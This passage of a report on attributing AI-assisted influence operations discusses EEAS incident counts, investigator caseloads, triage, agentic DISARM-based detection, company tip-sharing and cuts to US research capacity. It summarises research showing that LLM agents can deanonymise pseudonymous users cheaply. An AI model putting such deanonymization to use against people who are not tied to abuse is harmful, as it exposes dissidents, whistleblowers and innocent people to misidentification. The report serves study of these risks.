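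Alethea was almost certain that the posts were a response to the affidavit, but had only moderate confidence in the network's link to two known operations associated with Doppelgänger. The network's posts regularly followed the news, including the Paris Olympics and the arrest of Telegram's chief executive, so the affidavit may partly have been another topic to exploit. But that wouldn't explain the fake retractions, which were useful mainly for making people doubt the attribution. The change in reposting is weaker evidence because the operators might have bought the new accounts anyway.

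Investigators can prepare for fake retractions by keeping every finding and correction on a page they control, so that reporters can check a suspicious video against it. They also have to decide which methods to reveal. An operator can remove a shared tracking code in minutes once a report mentions it, but can't easily undo years of payments or company filings. It makes sense to publish the evidence readers need to test the claim, but to share easily removed clues only with outside reviewers, in confidence, while investigators still need them to find related sites.

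## Whether attribution can keep up with misuse

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, publishes one of the few regular counts of foreign influence operations. The EEAS (2026) recorded 540 incidents in 2025 and found that 147 of them (27%) involved AI, up from 41 a year earlier. It attributed 29% of the 540 incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It named no culprit for the remaining 65%, about 350 incidents.

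VPN Central's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online* presents the 29% and 6% as shares of "attributable" incidents, but they are shares of all incidents. The article's wording wrongly suggests that investigators traced most of the attributable cases to someone else.

According to the EEAS, the unattributed incidents showed signs of coordination with channels linked to known Russian or Chinese networks. Its analysts therefore often had a cluster and a suspected country, but not enough evidence to say who was responsible. Of the roughly 3,000 channels that appeared most often, 9.5% were official or state-controlled outlets and 4.5% had hidden links to a state. The other 86% were only "aligned" with a state, and as the Bangladeshi case showed, a sincere supporter can produce material that suits a party or government.

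The EEAS's count doesn't measure how much manipulation there is worldwide. The EEAS warns that it monitors only some regions and languages, and its analysis concentrates on Russia and China, so it is less likely to record campaigns by a domestic party or an Israeli contractor. It found 88% of the recorded content on X, partly because X's data was easier to get than other platforms'. The rise in recorded AI incidents from 41 to 147 probably reflects a real increase, since the tools have become so cheap, but some of it may come from analysts looking harder for AI.

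### When cases grow faster than hours

A simple calculation shows how a team can investigate more cases every year and still fall behind. Suppose it starts with 100 cases a year and 5,000 working hours, enough for 50 hours per case. Cases then grow by 50% a year and hours by 10%. These numbers are invented for illustration. After *t* years, the share of cases that the team can investigate in full is

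$$\left(\frac{1.10}{1.50}\right)^t$$

| Year | New cases | Hours available | Full investigations | Share of cases | Hours per case if the team covers all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 5,000 | 100 | 100% | 50 |
| 1 | 150 | 5,500 | 110 | 73% | 37 |
| 2 | 225 | 6,050 | 121 | 54% | 27 |
| 3 | 338 | 6,655 | 133 | 39% | 20 |

To cover every case in the third year, the team would need about two and a half times its actual hours, or would have to cut the time per case from 50 hours to just under 20.

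Automation may not be enough for the team to keep up. Suppose that, of the 50 hours each case takes, 30 go on collecting, translating and sorting material, and 20 on checking the evidence, asking for comment and deciding what to publish. Software that did the first part ten times faster would reduce a case to 23 hours, and the team could cover 86% of its cases in the third year. Even instant software would leave 20 hours of human work per case, slightly too much for the team to cover every case that year. By the fourth year, it would be well behind again.

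Each case may also take longer, because AI has removed many of the repetitive patterns that used to expose bot farms, as The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) argues.

### Deciding which cases deserve the time

The team could instead look briefly at every case and investigate only the most important ones in full. If a quick look takes five hours, the 338 cases in the third year take about 1,690 hours. The remaining time allows another 45 hours on each of 110 cases. The team completes 23 fewer full investigations than before, but it can choose which cases to investigate fully.

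Suppose 50 of the 338 cases are important. A team that picked 133 cases at random would investigate about 20 of them. If the team could recognise 80% of the important cases from a quick look, it would investigate 40. Triage could therefore do more good than a modest budget increase, provided investigators can tell early which cases matter.

It is hard to tell whether attribution can keep up with misuse, partly because few people have measured the effects of these campaigns. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports on generative AI's harms to the information environment, and only nine claimed to measure impact. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) also treats the effect on public opinion as an open question, even though AI can increase the quantity of propaganda and improve its quality.

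Reach is a crude substitute for impact, but investigators can use it to rule out many cases. According to VPN Central's summary of a Two Six Technologies study of fake accounts on X, a typical account got one like, reply or repost for every three to 50 posts. An average of 15 pro-Russian accounts a year had tens of thousands of followers and got 17 to 22 such responses per post. In 2026, 72% of these accounts' posts were original, compared with 10% across the wider set, and other accounts could then spread the material. An investigator with limited time should probably focus on those accounts rather than the thousands around them.

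Technical skill is a poor guide to the risk an account poses. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse. They added three components: who the user seemed to be, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or potential damage. Traditional risk formulas multiply these factors, so a zero for any one makes the total zero. With addition, an account that built working malware still gets a high score even if nobody has found a victim.

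Anthropic gave its maximum risk score of 100 to the suspected Chinese espionage group it exposed in November 2025. The median user tried 16 hacking techniques and this group used 30, but dozens of medium-risk users tried at least as many, and several low-risk users tried more. Ranking users by the number of techniques would therefore not have singled the group out. It stood out because it had connected the techniques so that an AI agent could carry out most of the attack. However, Anthropic's scores depend partly on its judgement of who the user was, so they don't prove that the highest-scoring accounts did the most damage.

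Investigators should also ask whether anyone would act on the attribution. Spending another 40 hours trying to identify the sponsor makes sense only if a court, a government or the public could use the result.

### What software can do for investigators

Language models can help with most stages of an investigation, though published measurements cover only some of them. During collection, agents can open and archive pages much faster than a person, but this doesn't help when a platform refuses access to the data.

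Translation lets a small team read posts in languages that none of its members know. Security services already use it this way, and Anthropic's report on misuse in 2026 includes a disturbing example of how much time it saves. According to Anthropic, a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious affairs once needed many teams of analysts but is now one office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

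Translation can remove evidence. A good translator would silently turn the Burke Institute's stray Russian word "svetofor" into "traffic light". An English translation also hides whether the original used Simplified or Traditional Chinese characters. Investigators should therefore keep the original text and have someone who knows the language read the passages that the attribution depends on.

The best test of automated investigation so far is by Tseng, Fernandez Toledano and colleagues, in *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media*, first posted in January 2026. DISARM is a public catalogue of the techniques that influence operations use, such as flooding a discussion with posts. The researchers built a system in which AI agents picked a technique, proposed what traces it would leave, and wrote database queries to look for them. The agents then broke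 each finding into separate claims and tested them. They worked in 15 rounds, with access to the results of all previous rounds.

The researchers ran the system on two human-labelled datasets. One contained posts on X from a Chinese campaign against the exiled businessman Guo Wengui. The other contained 595,814 comments from Moldovan Telegram channels before the country's 2025 election. Human analysts had identified 584 bots among its 30,297 accounts.

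A claim passed if it stated a clear threshold, the accounts that met the threshold had at least three times the odds of belonging to the operation, and the result was statistically significant. Only 24 of the 84 claims passed, 16 for the Telegram data and eight for X. Someone relying on the system would have had to check three or four claims, on average, to find one that held up.

The system's patterns still led to more than 30 Telegram accounts that behaved like bots and that the human analysts had missed, which would add about 5% to the original list. A run of 15 rounds took about 35 minutes and cost $11.40, so even a small newsroom could afford to use it to recheck a finished case. Tseng and colleagues don't report precision and recall for the system as a whole, and they recommend it as a research aid, with people making the final decision about each account.

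Its best result on X is less impressive than it looks because 617 of the 774 accounts in the dataset, or 80%, belonged to the operation. The agents noticed that many accounts dated from August 2018, and 97% of the accounts created that month belonged to the operation. If only one account in 100 belonged to it, as might happen in an ordinary search, an account created that month would have about an 8% chance of belonging to it.

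The system also missed some of the evidence that people had used, such as pairs of accounts that reposted the same messages within minutes of each other and Telegram accounts that kept linking to the same AI-generated videos. It couldn't separate two bot farms working at the same time, even if they were on opposite sides. That would be a serious problem for attribution, because an investigator could group two operators' accounts together and look for a single culprit.

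Two other limitations would matter more in a new case. The automatic check compares each claim with labels that people have already supplied, and a new case has none. The agents also start from a catalogue of manipulation and look for signs of it, so someone else has to suggest innocent explanations, such as that the accounts belong to a fan club. An investigator could ask a language model for such explanations, but would still have to find out which explanation is true.

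### Matching accounts to people

Identifying the person behind an account has usually taken the most patient work, as in the MrDeepFakes investigation. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do it automatically. Broadly, their software summarised what someone had revealed in their posts, searched for people who fitted the summary, and either named the best match or gave no answer.

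For one test, the researchers chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent to identify the users. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

A larger test went in the opposite direction, starting with 987 LinkedIn profiles and searching for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When the software was set to return only high-confidence matches, its recall was 45.1% at 99% precision. An older method that compared lists of employers, cities and similar details had a recall of 0.1%.

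Results were much worse when people had revealed less. When the researchers split each Reddit user's comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them, recall was 2.8% at 99% precision. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned only one film in both profiles and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly are easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. They argue that this inflates recall but not precision, because a cautious program should return no match when the evidence is weak. That seems reasonable for ordinary users but not for sockpuppets. A sockpuppet posing as a nurse's aide has an invented job, home town and family, and software that treats these details as true could lead an investigator to a real nurse's aide.

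Precision also depends on whether the right person is among the candidates at all. Let *π* be the chance that they are. Let *R* be the share of such people whom the software matches correctly, *W* the share it matches to the wrong person, and *F* the share of people missing from the list whom it matches to somebody anyway. Then, as Lermen and colleagues show,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+\pi W+(1-\pi)F}$$

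Suppose *R* is 50%, *W* is 0.5% and *F* is 1%. If the person has a 50% chance of being on the list, precision is 97%. If the chance is only 1%, precision falls to 33%, so two out of three names are wrong. The software can regain precision by answering less often. In one of the study's simulations, where only one person in 10,000 had a match, recall was still about 9% at 90% precision.

Investigators should therefore treat a match as a lead and check it against records the person didn't write. Even if 90% of matches were correct, a newspaper that published 50 of them would accuse about five innocent people. The Boston misidentification took a crowd of volunteers, but software could now produce similar mistakes for a few dollars each.

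The same ability exposes people who have good reasons to hide. A government could use it to identify dissidents, or an employer to look for a whistleblower. These people may be easier to find than a professional operator because what they write about their lives is usually true. The researchers also tested their agent on interviews with scientists, after Anthropic had removed some identifying details. They judged that it had correctly identified nine of the 33 scientists it tried to identify.

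Lermen and colleagues withheld their code and exact prompts, but they doubt that AI companies can block such searches, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or ranking. Investigators who use similar tools should limit them to accounts that other evidence already ties to an abuse campaign, and delete the names of everyone they rule out.

### Leads from other companies

Companies can also save time by telling each other where to look. OpenAI began investigating "No Bell", the pro-Russian campaign in Africa, after a lead from Meta. It found a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who wrote articles and social media posts about African politics.

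Each company had evidence that the other lacked. Meta had the Facebook pages, which posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. A few publicly listed administrators in Russia and Ukraine. One page, "Kenya Watchtower", was originally called "Farmtown5", so the operators had probably bought it from someone unconnected with the campaign. OpenAI had the drafts and detailed corrections in Russian that the user attributed to a manager.

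The corrections show that the user was working for someone, but OpenAI didn't name the manager or an employer. It found 53 articles online under the name of the supposed Norwegian-trained scholar. The scholar's photograph appeared on an old networking profile of a law student in St Petersburg. The student's picture may have been stolen, so it would be wrong to treat the student as the author.

A tip in the other direction, from OpenAI to Anthropic, led to the Kenyan user who ordered posts in batches of 50. OpenAI said that someone it had already dealt with was active again, and Anthropic found a related campaign on Claude. The posts praised Kenya's energy minister for stopping an increase in electricity prices and claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election.

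Anthropic removed the account but couldn't identify the people behind it. The company thought the campaign was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition but found no evidence that the government was involved. The same user also promoted shops, and Anthropic notes that Kenyan agencies often pay local influencers for this kind of work. It is therefore a good guess that an agency ran the campaign for a political client, but the client could be a party, a politician or a private supporter with some money.

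The tip made it much quicker to find the account, but it didn't provide the missing evidence about the sponsor, because neither company can see who pays an agency in Nairobi. A Kenyan reporter with contacts in the advertising business might have a better chance of finding out. Anthropic rated the campaign Category One, the lowest level on the Breakout Scale, so it may not have justified much more investigation.

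### Common formats and closed lists

Sharing is faster when everyone records evidence the same way. STIX, a format from cybersecurity, breaks a case into separate entries, such as domains, accounts and campaigns, and records the links between them. Each entry can carry its own confidence score. The EEAS encoded all 540 of its incidents in STIX. DISARM supplies codes for behaviour, so analysts in Belgium and Taiwan can use the same code for flooding a discussion even if their reports describe it differently.

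A partner can load a record in a common format into a database and immediately search for the same domains, without retyping them from a PDF. But a common format also spreads mistakes quickly. If one team wrongly links two websites, ten partners may import the link, and 11 organisations may later appear to agree. A record should therefore state who first made each link and what evidence they used.

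Catalogues of hacking techniques also lag behind what operators do. Guru and colleagues mapped 13,873 observations of hacking activity onto MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue. ATT&CK had a code for every individual action but none for an AI agent choosing the next step by itself, which distinguished the most dangerous users. Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE.

Several bodies share this material. The EU's Rapid Alert System connects its institutions and member states, and the FIMI-ISAC does a similar job for civil-society groups. The EEAS launched a situational awareness hub in 2025 to turn analysis into action more quickly. AI companies mostly share it with selected partners.

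People outside the AI companies and their partners get less information about these campaigns. Anthropic described the full list of the French agency's fake news sites as "available separately", and in several other cases it shared indicators with industry and research partners. Guru and colleagues published their results without identifying the accounts, which protects users but prevents anyone from checking a particular case. Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since operators could use a public list to see which sites to abandon. But a small newsroom without access to the shared information may spend weeks finding domains that a company has already identified.

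### Staff, money and lawsuits

Someone has to follow up even good leads, and the United States now has fewer people doing this work. In 2023 the conservative group America First Legal sued researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory and elsewhere, and Republicans in Congress demanded their documents. Stanford's legal costs ran into the millions of dollars, according to news reports. By June 2024 the observatory had lost its founding director and research manager, and journalists reported that Stanford was winding it down. The university denied dismantling it and said the observatory's work on child safety would continue.

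The government made deeper cuts in 2025. In February the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April the State Department closed the successor to its Global Engagement Center, which had tracked foreign propaganda, and the National Science Foundation began cancelling research grants on misinformation. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) noted in August that the government was pulling back just as AI was speeding up influence campaigns. A Lawfare podcast on the GoLaxy documents also linked the growing difficulty of detecting campaigns to cuts in platforms' integrity teams.

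Foreign researchers faced another threat in 2025, when the State Department announced that it would deny visas to people it considered complicit in censoring Americans. Masnick (2026) writes in *Rubio Wanted To Ban 'Censors' From Entering The US* that the policy covered people who had worked in disinformation research, fact-checking or content moderation. Non-citizens already in the country could face deportation. In December 2025, the department barred five Europeans, including a former EU commissioner and the leaders of groups that study online hate and disinformation.

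The Coalition for Independent Technology Research sued, and on 14 July 2026 a federal judge in Washington, James Boasberg, blocked the policy (Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers*, Reuters). Boasberg found that it probably violated the First Amendment, because researchers could reasonably fear for their immigration status "simply because they work in content moderation". Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* describes the block as temporary. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* page still listed the lawsuit as ongoing in November.

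The ruling can't restore lost grants or jobs. By late 2026, AI companies were publishing regular threat reports and the EU was expanding its monitoring, while American universities and agencies had lost much of their capacity. EU regulators had still not approved any academic's request for platforms' private data. Attribution now depends more on companies and governments, which have their own interests, and fewer outsiders are left to check their claims.

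### Did the research encourage censorship?

Critics of the field have a more serious argument than their methods might suggest. During the 2020 US election, Stanford and the University of Washington led the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about voting and reported some posts to platforms. Many of the posts came from ordinary Americans, and some of the leads came from state and local officials through a nonprofit that received federal money. House Republicans argued in 2023 that the government had used the partnership to suppress lawful speech that it couldn't suppress directly.

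A platform that fears regulation may feel pressured to act on a report from a government-connected group, even if no official orders it to. Critics can also point to Hamilton 68, whose secret list included real Americans and helped journalists dismiss their opinions as Russian.

The researchers reply that they had no power to remove anything. By the partnership's own count, platforms acted on about 35% of the links it reported, and more often added a label than removed the post. Masnick argues that only officials, or people working directly at their request, can censor protected speech, and that platforms have their own right to decide what to publish. In June 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a related case against the Biden administration because the plaintiffs hadn't shown standing to sue. It didn't decide whether officials had unlawfully pressured platforms.

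Masnick is right that studying propaganda or advising a platform isn't censorship in itself, but whether a particular group was acting for officials depends on who asked for what. Secretary of State Marco Rubio justified the visa restrictions by accusing foreign officials of censoring American companies and citizens. That is at best an argument for restricting those officials, and a poor reason to exclude a researcher who has no power over any platform.

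The criticism applies less to attribution than to fact-checking. An investigator who shows that one company runs 400 accounts posing as Americans gives readers more information and doesn't have to judge whether the accounts' opinions are true. The danger is that an investigator will mistakenly group real people's accounts with fake ones, and a platform that trusts the finding will silence those people. Research groups could answer much of the criticism by publishing how often they report accounts to platforms, what the platforms do in response, and which requests came from a government. They should also report deceptive behaviour rather than opinions, and tell platforms how confident they are about each account.

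### Ways to add capacity

Shared funding would directly increase the hours available for attribution. Several foundations, governments and companies could pay into one fund, so that no single donor could end a project by withdrawing. The fund could pay for what every team needs, such as archives, data access and translators. But in the invented example, if more money were the only change, keeping up would take two and a half times the planned hours by the third year, and more after that. If AI companies were the main donors, the fund would need a board they didn't control, because the researchers would be checking those companies' claims.

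Vetted access to company evidence would cost much less. A few outside reviewers could sign confidentiality agreements, read the prompts and account records in a sample of cases, and publish whether the evidence justified the stated confidence. The UAE case, with its unpublished master file, would be a good first case. Ten such reviews a year wouldn't clear a backlog, but readers could use them to judge how far to trust the other cases. The company shouldn't choose the sample or veto the conclusions. Reviewers would also need to protect victims and users whose chats had nothing to do with the abuse.

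Legal support can save teams time, because a single lawsuit can take up a small group's whole year even if it wins. Reporters Shield, a membership scheme for investigative newsrooms, helps its members pay for their legal defence. Another model, used in the visa case, is for a coalition to sue on behalf of researchers who might be afraid to do so alone. A defence fund can't restore a cancelled grant, and it shouldn't protect a group from the consequences of a careless accusation. It could require members to keep records of their evidence and correct mistakes promptly.

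Investigating fewer cases more thoroughly needs no new money, and it is probably the best choice for most small teams. They could publish the other clusters as unattributed, with their indicators, so others can continue the work. This would be more useful than a hasty attribution, such as "linked to Russia", that nobody can check.

Teams may all choose the same famous culprits, leaving campaigns in Kenya or Bangladesh unexamined because foreign donors and readers care less about them. Teams can reduce this risk by choosing some cases at random. If the team in the example chose ten of its 110 full investigations this way, it would occasionally waste 45 hours on a trivial campaign, but it would also learn what its quick look was missing.
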